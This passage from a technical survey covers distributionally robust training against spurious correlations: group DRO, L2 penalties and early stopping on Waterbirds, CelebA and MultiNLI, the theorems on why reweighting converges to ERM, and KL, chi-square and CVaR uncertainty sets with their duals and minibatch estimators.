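Sagawa and colleagues showed the problem with ResNet50 on the image datasets and BERT, an early pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. Their standard runs lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. They tried two ways of preventing a perfect fit. An *L2 penalty* adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the objective to keep the parameters small. They raised $\lambda$ from ResNet50's usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. *Early stopping* ended training after one epoch for ResNet50 and three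 for BERT.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, worst group (training / test) | Group DRO, worst group (training / test) | Average on test set (ERM / group DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% / 60.0% | 100.0% / 76.9% | 97.3% / 97.4% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% / 41.1% | 100.0% / 41.1% | 94.8% / 94.7% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% / 65.7% | 99.0% / 66.4% | 82.5% / 82.0% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% / 21.3% | 97.5% / 84.6% | 95.7% / 96.6% |
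| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% / 37.8% | 93.4% / 86.7% | 95.8% / 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% / 6.7% | 74.2% / 86.0% | 93.8% / 93.2% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% / 25.0% | 85.1% / 88.3% | 94.6% / 91.8% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% / 66.0% | 83.3% / 77.7% | 82.8% / 81.4% |

With standard settings, ERM and group DRO tied at 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and nearly tied on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, although both networks classified every training photograph correctly. This gap is consistent with the vanishing-loss argument, which implies that the robust objective has the same value for any two perfectly fitted networks. Two training runs may still end at different ones.

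The strong penalty alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA. When a network can no longer fit every example, the average loss rises least if its errors fall on a rare group. Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average, so its worst-group training accuracy stayed above 93%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so Group DRO kept most of that accuracy on new photographs.

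Early stopping gave similar gains on the image datasets. On MultiNLI, early stopping worked but L2 regularisation did not. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalties between 0.01 and 10 on BERT, and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell.

Reproducing the effect of these penalties also requires the same learning rates. To keep training stable, Sagawa and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA to 0.00001 on both. Each gradient step shrinks the parameters in proportion to the learning rate times $\lambda$, so the shrinkage per step rose 100-fold on both datasets, far less than $\lambda$ itself did.

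### Group adjustments and fixed weights

Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap differs between groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues based their size term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ on bounds on generalisation error, which typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

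$C=2$ gave the best validation result on Waterbirds among integer values from 0 to 5. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$, the small groups improved further at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy barely changed.

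Giving a small group extra weight is no substitute for regularisation. If the network already fits that group perfectly, the extra weight multiplies a gradient of almost zero.

A simpler alternative to group DRO fixes the group weights in advance. *Upweighting* gives every group the same total weight, which Sagawa and colleagues did by sampling from all groups equally often. They tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method before comparing them. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

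| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Upweighting came close to group DRO on the image datasets. Group DRO had an extra parameter to tune, the adjustment $C$, which may explain its lead on Waterbirds. Without the adjustment, it reached only 84.6% and 86.0% in the regularised runs. On MultiNLI, upweighting did worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group.

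If the loss is convex, there is always a set of fixed weights for which the robust solution also minimises the weighted loss. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0 for every choice of weights. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the robust problem first.

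### The generalised-reweighting theorem

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger reason for ties like the one on CelebA by proving that, under certain conditions, the robust method and ERM converge to the same model. The theorem covers *generalised reweighting*, meaning any method that gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This includes ERM, which keeps the weights equal; upweighting, which keeps them fixed; and group DRO and most other DRO methods, which change them during training.

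The simplest case is a linear model $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\bigl(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\bigr)x_i .$$

The theorem assumes that the inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), that every example's weight settles at a positive value, and that the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough. The training loss then goes to zero, and the final parameters don't depend on the weights. The argument has three steps:

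1. Every update adds multiples of the inputs to $\theta$, so after any number of updates $\theta=\theta^{(0)}+\sum_j c_jx_j$ for some numbers $c_1,\dots,c_n$.
2. Zero training loss means $\theta\cdot x_i=y_i$ for every example, which gives $n$ linear equations, $\sum_j c_j\,(x_j\cdot x_i)=y_i-\theta^{(0)}\cdot x_i$, in the $n$ unknowns $c_j$.
3. Because the inputs are linearly independent, these equations have exactly one solution. The weights do not appear in them, so they affect only the path to that solution.

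Zhai and colleagues checked this by training a model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

In classification, the logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so the parameters grow without limit and only their direction settles. For linear models, that direction is the max-margin classifier's, whatever the weights. The exponential tail of the loss explains why. An example that the model classifies correctly by a large margin $m$ has a loss of about $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes this to

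$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)} .$$

So a weight of 86 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 4.5, which matters at a margin of 5 but not at 500. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) notes that repeating rare examples has no more lasting effect than weighting them.

Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to very wide, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and a particular random initialisation. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. As the width $\tilde d$ grows, the difference between its predictions under reweighting and under ERM shrinks at least as fast as $\tilde d^{-1/4}$.

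Weak regularisation does not change the outcome much. If an L2 penalty on the distance from the initial parameters still lets the training loss fall below $\epsilon$, a very wide network's predictions stay within order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of those from unpenalised ERM. In the test with six digits, the three methods reached the same solution with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. They reached different solutions with a coefficient of 10, which also kept the training loss well above zero.

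The result for wide networks with logistic loss is much weaker. A penalised network is guaranteed to agree with a fixed max-margin classifier only where that classifier's score exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\ln 2\epsilon}$. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.00000001 only about halves this threshold. Zhai and colleagues have no theorem for unpenalised networks with this loss, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down.

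*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) fills part of that gap for overparameterised networks whose output quadruples when all their parameters double. For these networks, fixed positive weights do not change the max-margin problem that training solves in the limit, but they may affect which solution training reaches if the problem has several.

### Where practice escapes the theorem

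These theorems describe the limit of infinite training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, point out that even linear models converge to the max-margin solution exponentially slowly. The 17-point gap between group DRO and ERM after 300 epochs on Waterbirds therefore does not contradict the theorems, which also do not cover a ResNet50.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also explain why weights help early on. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ERM, the network had learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

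In their simplified model of this process, common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, and the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label data. Under ERM, the last distinction takes $\sqrt R$ times as long as the first. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size reduce this ratio to

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt R+1}\le\sqrt2 .$$

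For $R=10$, the ratio falls from 3.16 to 1.13, but both methods end at the same solution. The model uses squared loss and describes how classes are learned during training, so it supports early stopping for spurious correlations only by analogy.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks until the training loss was close to zero, giving the classes equal influence either by weighting the loss or by sampling the rare class more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on and ended no better than without balancing. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent most of the collapse. Zhai and colleagues are more sceptical, citing large comparisons on real applications in which reweighting did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping.

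The theorem doesn't apply to strong penalties, because they keep the training loss away from zero. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* still describes them as part of how group DRO works. The evidence beyond ResNets is mixed. *STaR-DRO* (2026) trains the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a group-robust objective. Raising weight decay (a close relative of the L2 penalty) from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered its validation loss in all nine groups. But *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that an L2 penalty restored some effect of the importance weights in a two-class image task and none under class imbalance.

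Another remedy is to change the loss function. If the loss falls with the margin $m$ like $m^{-\alpha}$ instead of $e^{-m}$, a weight $w$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, however large the margin grows. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, tried such a loss on the six digits and compared parameter vectors scaled to length 1. When training stopped, the distance between the reweighted models and ERM was about 0.06 with logistic loss, but with the new loss it was over 0.22 and still growing. An experiment on six images is weak evidence about accuracy on real data, however. Label smoothing also keeps losses above zero, and retraining only the last layer on frozen features can work if there are too few features to fit every example.

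### Model size and pretraining

A smaller network might avoid the problem because it cannot memorise the training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this with upweighted groups in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet10, a small image network. The narrowest version misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group but reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy on the test set. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group test accuracy below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher.

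On Waterbirds, a logistic regression trained on random combinations of frozen features from a pretrained network reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy with 90 combinations, but at most 57.6% with enough combinations to fit every training photograph. Freezing the features therefore doesn't by itself prevent this loss of accuracy.

Their explanation is that training favours small parameters, and memorising an example makes the parameters larger. A Waterbirds model that relies on the background must memorise the 240 training photographs with the wrong background, while one that relies on the bird must memorise every photograph in which the bird is hard to recognise. If the bird were hard to recognise in 10% of the 4,795 photographs, the model that relies on it would have to memorise about 480, twice as many as the model that relies on the background.

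They prove a version of this for a linear model with many noise features that it can use to memorise examples. With at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example and a spurious feature much less noisy than the real one, the model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Under similar conditions, an upweighted model without noise features misclassifies less than a quarter. In their simulations, larger models stopped doing worse once the groups were equal in size. Discarding majority examples had the same effect on CelebA and Waterbirds, so larger models do worse only when the data are imbalanced.

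Newer results for pretrained models are more favourable to larger models. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned image and language models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a suitable class-balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse on the worst group.

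Pretraining may help by giving the model a better starting point. By the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, the final parameters in the linear case depend on the starting point as well as the training data, so a better start can improve the model even if the example weights have no effect. However, LaBonte and colleagues used ERM with balanced classes, and their largest model is tiny by current standards, so their results don't establish that group DRO doesn't need regularisation in a large pretrained model.

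### Detecting and fixing an idle objective

A developer can check whether the robust objective still affects training by plotting each group's training loss, training accuracy, validation accuracy and weight $q_g$. It no longer does if the worst group on the validation set has a training accuracy near 100% and a training loss near zero. This happened in the standard group DRO run on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 100.0% in training and 41.1% on the test set. The group weights also stop changing, but this is a less reliable sign because they do so whenever the group losses are equal, even if those losses are high.

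Low worst-group accuracy in both training and validation suggests underfitting rather than overfitting. On CelebA, ERM with a strong penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 40.4% in training and 37.8% on the test set. The gap was small, but the model fit the group poorly even in training. More regularisation would not help such a model. It needs an objective that gives the group more weight or, if it already uses group DRO, a weaker penalty or longer training.

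When the robust objective has little effect because the network fits every example, the stopping time is the first thing to change. If the developer has saved the model at regular intervals, this needs no new training run, and the developer can keep the saved model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. One epoch was enough for Sagawa and colleagues on both image datasets, so the saved models should include some from very early in training.

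If none of them is good enough, the next step is to raise the L2 penalty by a factor of ten at a time, with a lower learning rate if training becomes unstable, until worst-group training accuracy drops below 100%. If the smallest group still has a much larger gap than the others, the term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ is worth adding. Tuning the step size for the group weights can wait, since it has almost no effect while every loss is near zero.

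## KL, chi-square and CVaR sets: reweighting examples without group labels

Many datasets lack the group labels that group DRO needs, and a model may use a shortcut nobody has thought of. KL, chi-square and CVaR sets need no group labels, because they let the weight of each training example change separately. If the model fails on a small group, its examples should have high losses, so the worst distribution in the set should give them extra weight.

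### The three sets and their duals

Let $q_i$ be the weight of example $i$. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and under ERM each of them is $1/n$, so $nq_i$ is the factor by which a distribution raises or lowers the weight of an example. The sets limit these factors in different ways:

$$\text{KL: }\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\log(nq_i)\le\rho,\qquad \text{chi-square: }\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(nq_i-1)^2\le\rho,\qquad \text{CVaR: }nq_i\le\frac1\alpha\ \text{ for every } i.$$

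The KL (Kullback–Leibler) condition limits the average logarithm of the factor, the chi-square condition limits its average squared distance from 1, and the CVaR condition caps the factor itself. The worst distribution under this cap puts as much weight as allowed on the examples with the highest losses, so its expected loss is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) puts a factor of ½ in front of the chi-square divergence, which halves the radius of any given set. Comparing radii across papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines the divergence.

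Finding the worst weights directly is a problem in $n$ unknowns. Each set has a *dual*, an equivalent minimisation over one number. For the KL set, choose any $\lambda>0$ and define the weights

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}} .$$

Substituting this definition shows that for any weights $q$,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\lambda\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)=\lambda\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Bigr)-\lambda\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

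The last sum is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$, which is never negative. Dropping it and using the limit $\rho$ on the left gives an upper bound on the expected loss of every distribution in the set. The bound holds for every $\lambda$, and the smallest such bound is exact:

$$\max_{q}\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\min_{\lambda>0}\Bigl\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

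The bound is exact because, at the best $\lambda$, the divergence of $p$ from equal weights is $\rho$, so $p$ belongs to the set and reaches the bound. If the radius is large enough to allow all the weight on the worst example, the minimum is the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, which is the largest loss. The term with the logarithm is called the *tilted loss* in machine learning, and the whole minimum is called the *entropic value at risk* in finance, with a tail fraction of $e^{-\rho}$.

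The other two duals use a threshold $\eta$ and ignore every loss below it. With $(z)_+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, they are

$$\text{chi-square: }\min_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr\},\qquad \text{CVaR: }\min_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Bigr\}.$$

If the chi-square radius is small, the worst case is simply the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the losses.

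The duals also show how an example's weight depends on its loss. Under KL, the weight grows exponentially, as $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. Under chi-square it is proportional to $\ell-\eta$, and under CVaR it is the same for every loss above the threshold. For two examples with losses of 2 and 4, KL with $\lambda=1$ gives the second 7.4 times the weight of the first, chi-square with $\eta=0$ gives it twice the weight, and CVaR with a threshold below 2 gives both the same weight.

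### A calculation with ten examples

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on nine examples and 2.0 on a tenth. The mean loss is 0.29. With $\lambda=1$, the KL weight of the hard example is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+9e^{0.1}}=\frac{7.39}{7.39+9.95}=0.43 .$$

The worst-case loss is then 0.43 × 2.0 + 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.91. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is about 0.36, so this is the worst case for a KL set of that radius. The CVaR over the worst fifth is the average of 2.0 and 0.1, which is 1.05, and over the worst tenth it is 2.0.

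Comparing the sets fairly requires a common standard for their size. For example, each set could be made just large enough to contain every weighting that puts half the weight on each of two of the ten examples.

| Set | Size | Weight of the hard example | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | $\alpha=0.2$ | 50% | 1.05 |
| Chi-square | $\rho=4$ | 70% | 1.43 |
| KL | $\rho=\log5=1.61$ | 86% | 1.74 |

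This order holds generally, because with sizes matched in this way, the chi-square set contains the CVaR set and the KL set contains the chi-square set. CVaR therefore gives the least pessimistic objective for a developer who wants to cover every subset above a certain size and nothing more extreme.

### The radius needed to cover a small group

A distribution that puts equal weight on $m$ of the $n$ examples and no weight on the rest multiplies the weight of each of those $m$ examples by $n/m$. A KL set contains this distribution if its radius is at least $\log(n/m)$, a chi-square set if its radius is at least $n/m-1$, and a CVaR set if its fraction is at most $m/n$. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, so $n/m$ is 85.6 for this group. The KL radius must therefore be at least 4.45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the chi-square radius at least 84.6, and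 the CVaR fraction at most 0.0117. If the chi-square divergence is defined with a factor of ½, the minimum radius is 42.3.

A much smaller set is enough to cover an equal mixture of the four groups. That mixture raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 25%. It lies at a KL divergence of 1.0 and a chi-square divergence of 6.35, and covering it with a CVaR set requires a fraction of 0.047. A model trained with such a set has some protection against the equal mixture, but no guarantee for waterbirds on land alone.

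These sets do not depend on which examples belong to the same group. A set large enough to include equal weights on the 56 waterbirds on land also includes equal weights on any other 56 photographs, so the worst-case loss is at least the average over the 56 photographs with the highest losses. Those may be blurred landbirds on land or mislabelled photographs. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) raises the problem of weight going to mislabelled examples and hard examples from the majority. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) calls such sets overly pessimistic, partly because they tend to include distributions that are very difficult to learn.

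Making the set smaller may exclude the group that matters. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) explains that the set must contain the test distributions of interest, but that a set that is too large may contain distributions on which no model can do well.

### What happens with the 0-1 loss

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) go further than the complaint about pessimism. Their first theorem concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. If one model has a lower ordinary error rate than another, it also has a lower worst-case error rate over the set, unless both worst cases are 1. As long as a worst case below 1 is achievable, exactly the same models minimise the ordinary and worst-case error rates.

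The reason is that the 0-1 loss takes only two values. The worst distribution raises the weight of all wrong answers by the same factor, whichever groups they come from, so the worst case depends only on how many wrong answers there are. For an error rate $e$, it is

$$\text{CVaR: }\min\{1,\,e/\alpha\},\qquad \text{chi-square: }e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}\ \text{ until this reaches 1}.$$

For KL, it is the largest error rate $w$ with $w\log\frac we+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-e}\le\rho$. All of these rise with $e$ until they reach 1.

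The Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues show how badly this fits the aim of protecting small groups. Their tuned ERM model had an average error of 3.0%, and their group DRO model had 6.5%. With $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR of the 0-1 loss is 30% for ERM and 65% for group DRO, so ERM scores better even though group DRO's worst-group accuracy was about 28 points higher. If the uncertainty set is large enough to cover waterbirds on land, the CVaR is 100% for both models and cannot rank them.

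The theorem therefore matters for validation as well as training. Hu and colleagues point out that choosing hyperparameters by the worst-case 0-1 loss over such a set selects the settings with the lowest error on the training distribution. This loss cannot replace worst-group accuracy when the validation set has no group labels.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves the CVaR formula directly and shows that it need not hold for randomised models. Suppose three models each misclassify a different one of ten examples. Each has an error rate of 10% and a CVaR of 1 over the worst tenth. Choosing one of the three at random for every prediction leaves the average error at 10%, but no example has an expected error above one third, so the CVaR falls to 0.33. Randomising doesn't lower the CVaR if all the models misclassify the same waterbirds.

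### What happens with the training loss

Training uses a *surrogate loss* such as cross-entropy because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues have two further results for surrogate losses.

One of them covers the ideal case where the learner knows the true training distribution and can choose any function. The divergence must be differentiable, and the loss must be *classification-calibrated*, meaning that minimising its average also gives the most accurate classifier. With two classes, the loss must also depend only on the margin; with more, it must treat all classes alike. Logistic, hinge, exponential and softmax cross-entropy losses all qualify. Under these assumptions, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the *Bayes-optimal* classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the training distribution. Every other solution makes the same predictions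 as that classifier wherever the worst-case distribution puts any weight.

Suppose that 70% of the photographs with a certain blurred appearance show waterbirds. If the model favoured "landbird" on them, the waterbirds would have the higher loss and gain weight, so their weighted share would rise above 70% and the model would do best to predict "waterbird". If the model favours "waterbird", the landbirds gain weight, which may lower the predicted probability of "waterbird" towards a half but not below it. Robust training therefore makes the model less confident without changing the label it predicts.

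The last theorem drops the ideal assumptions and covers finite data, any differentiable loss and any parametric model with a single output score, including a neural network. For every stationary point of the robust problem, there is a *steeper* loss for which that point is also stationary under ERM. The steeper loss's derivative is the original derivative times a factor that never falls as the original loss rises.

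KL gives a simple example. For fixed $\lambda$, minimising the tilted loss is equivalent to minimising the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. The logistic loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so with $\lambda=1$ this average is

$$\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i}=1+\frac1n\sum_i e^{-m_i}.$$

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the exponential loss, so training a linear classifier on the worst distribution for this $\lambda$ is equivalent to ERM with the exponential loss. Hu and colleagues show that, under a mild condition that always holds for KL, the steeper loss made from a convex, margin-based loss is classification-calibrated. Minimising it therefore still favours low error on the training distribution. The steeper loss is also more sensitive to outliers than the original.

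They also trained linear classifiers on eight public datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5. In 12 comparisons, they measured the worst-case error under changes in the proportions of the classes or of subcategories within them. Reweighting individual examples did worse than ERM in nine comparisons, better in two and equally well in one. On handwritten digits grouped into broader classes, the worst-case error over changes in the digits' proportions was 22.6% for ERM and 23.2% for reweighting individual examples.

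### Where improvements are still possible

Example reweighting could still help against spurious correlations despite these results. The theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier isn't a problem when the input determines the label. In a clear photograph the bird is visible, so a perfect classifier for the Waterbirds training distribution would also be right in every group. Spurious correlations cause problems because real models don't reach that classifier, and the theorem doesn't apply to models that fall short of it.

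When a model cannot fit every example, a steeper loss changes which ones it fits poorly. Duchi and Namkoong study a simple case in which one estimate $\theta$ is used for several populations with different means $\theta_v$ and the same normally distributed noise. With squared loss, the CVaR solution for $\alpha=1$ is the overall mean. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, it approaches the *minimax* estimate, which minimises the largest loss across the populations. If 90% of the data are centred on 0 and 10% on 1, the estimate moves from 0.1 to 0.5 without population labels. They prove a similar result for linear regression with several populations.

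These examples use squared loss for both training and evaluation, so the theorem about the 0-1 loss does not apply to them. Continuous losses can also allow gains in classification. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers with hinge loss on 100 simulated examples, 10% of which had flipped labels, and then rotated the true decision boundary in the test data. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation. Under large rotations, the order reversed, and the model trained with the largest uncertainty set did best. However, they plotted hinge loss rather than accuracy.

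For worst-group accuracy, the most promising change is to make all examples in a group share one weight. Hu and colleagues do this by putting the KL or chi-square limit on the weights of groups instead of examples. With KL, the weight of group $g$ is proportional to $n_ge^{L_g/\lambda}$. If the four Waterbirds groups have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.3, as in the group DRO example, $\lambda=0.5$ raises the share of the total weight given to waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 15%. Very large values of $\lambda$ give ERM, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the objective becomes that of group DRO. In all 12 comparisons, this method either beat ERM or came within 0.1 points of it. On the digits it cut the worst-case error from 22.6% to 19.9% but raised the ordinary error from 13.3% to 17.3%.

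That solution brings back the need for group labels. Several methods instead restrict the weights without naming groups:

- *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) lets the distribution of inputs change but not the distribution of labels for a given input. An example then cannot gain weight just because its own label is wrong.
- *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* replaces the free weights with a generative model of the data, which must stay close to the training distribution.
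- *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* requires that simple functions be able to define the subpopulations that gain weight. A background could meet this condition, but an arbitrary collection of 56 difficult photographs could not.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) continues the work on structured sets. All these restrictions replace group labels with an assumption about which shifts are plausible, so they help only if the real shortcut fits that assumption.

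### Training with minibatches

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the average of the example gradients under the worst-case weights. Computing those weights exactly requires the loss of every training example at every step. Finding the worst-case weights within each minibatch avoids this, but underestimates the worst-case loss on average. For example, the CVaR of a batch is a minimum over a threshold $\eta$, and the average of the minima for separate batches is at most the minimum of the average over a single shared $\eta$.

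The bias can be large. Half of all batches of five drawn from the ten examples above contain the hard example and have a worst-tenth CVaR of 2.0, while the other half have a CVaR of 0.1. The average is 1.05, just over half the true value. On Waterbirds, a random batch of 128 photographs contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of such batches contain none.

For CVaR and chi-square sets, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce this bias with a *multilevel Monte Carlo* estimator. It works as follows:

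1. Compute an estimate from a small batch.
2. Draw a larger batch size at random, with large sizes much rarer than small ones, and compute an estimate from a batch of that size.
3. Split the larger batch in half, compute the estimate for each half, and subtract the average of the two from the estimate for the whole batch.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of having drawn that size, and add it to the first estimate.

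On average, each difference corrects the bias between one batch size and the next. The corrections therefore add up to what a very large batch would give, even though most steps use few examples.

For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations that Levy and colleagues' method needs depends on the size of the ambiguity set, but not on the number of training examples or parameters. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) compares the computation needed to reach a solution within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case loss. The table applies its formulas to $\epsilon=0.01$ and ambiguity sets just large enough to cover the 56 waterbirds on land. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

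| Method | Cost formula | CVaR | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples at every step | $n\epsilon^{-2}$ | 48 million | 48 million |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ for CVaR, $\rho\epsilon^{-3}$ for chi-square | 0.9 million | 42 million |
| Carmon and Hausler | $n\epsilon^{-2/3}+\epsilon^{-2}$ | 0.1 million | 0.1 million |

The chi-square column uses a radius of 42.3, which includes the factor of ½. Multilevel Monte Carlo saves a lot for CVaR here but almost nothing for chi-square. Carmon and Hausler's method repeatedly solves the problem within a small ball around the current parameters, where the losses cannot change much. It also works for other divergences, including KL.

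Another option is to run stochastic gradient descent directly on the dual, but Carmon and Hausler call this notoriously unstable. In the KL dual, the exponential causes the instability. If the model gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61, and with $\lambda=0.2$ the exponential $e^{4.61/0.2}$ is about ten billion, so one such example can outweigh everything the model has learned from the rest of the batch.

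### Hardness-weighted sampling

For deep networks, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, turn the KL weights into sampling probabilities. They fix $\lambda$ instead of the radius and write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$. Their algorithm keeps a list of the most recent loss computed for each training example and repeats these steps:

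1. Compute probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta\ell_i}$ from the stored losses, and draw a batch with them.
2. Run the network on the batch to get new losses.
3. If desired, multiply each example's gradient by $e^{\beta(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{stored}})}$, clipped to a fixed range, to correct for outdated losses.
4. Replace the stored losses and update the network as in ordinary training.

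In the ten-example case with $\beta=1$, the hard example makes up 43% of the draws. Once its loss has fallen to 0.5, it makes up 14%, and the share of each easy example rises from 6% to 10%. The algorithm then draws the easy examples more often, which refreshes their stored losses. These updates matter most with data augmentation, where the stored loss comes from a differently altered version of the image.

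The method needs little extra memory or computation, since it only stores one number per training example and calculates the probabilities. Fidon and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough ReLU network and a small enough learning rate, the version without the correction very probably reaches an approximate stationary point of the robust loss, which may still be far from the minimum. In their brain-scan experiments, the method reduced the spread of segmentation quality between patients by 2% for two tumour regions, a modest gain that provides little evidence about spurious correlations.

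For smaller problems, *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a Python library whose 14 formulations include KL, chi-square and CVaR training. The library gives exact solutions for linear and kernel models and approximate ones for neural networks and tree ensembles. Optimising the exact KL solver cut its running time on 10,000 examples from 32 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

### Choosing λ or the radius

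Some papers instead use these sets to allow for chance variation in a finite sample, with a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For Waterbirds, $1/n$ is about 0.0002, thousands of times smaller than the KL radius of 4.45 that covers waterbirds on land. A developer who copies a radius from such a paper will get results very close to ERM.

A developer can also set $\lambda$ directly instead of the radius, as Fidon and colleagues do, which avoids searching at each step for the $\lambda$ that matches a given radius. For KL, $\lambda$ is also easy to interpret, because a difference of $\Delta$ between two losses multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. An example whose loss is higher by 2 gets 7.4 times the weight with $\lambda=1$ and 22,000 times the weight with $\lambda=0.2$.

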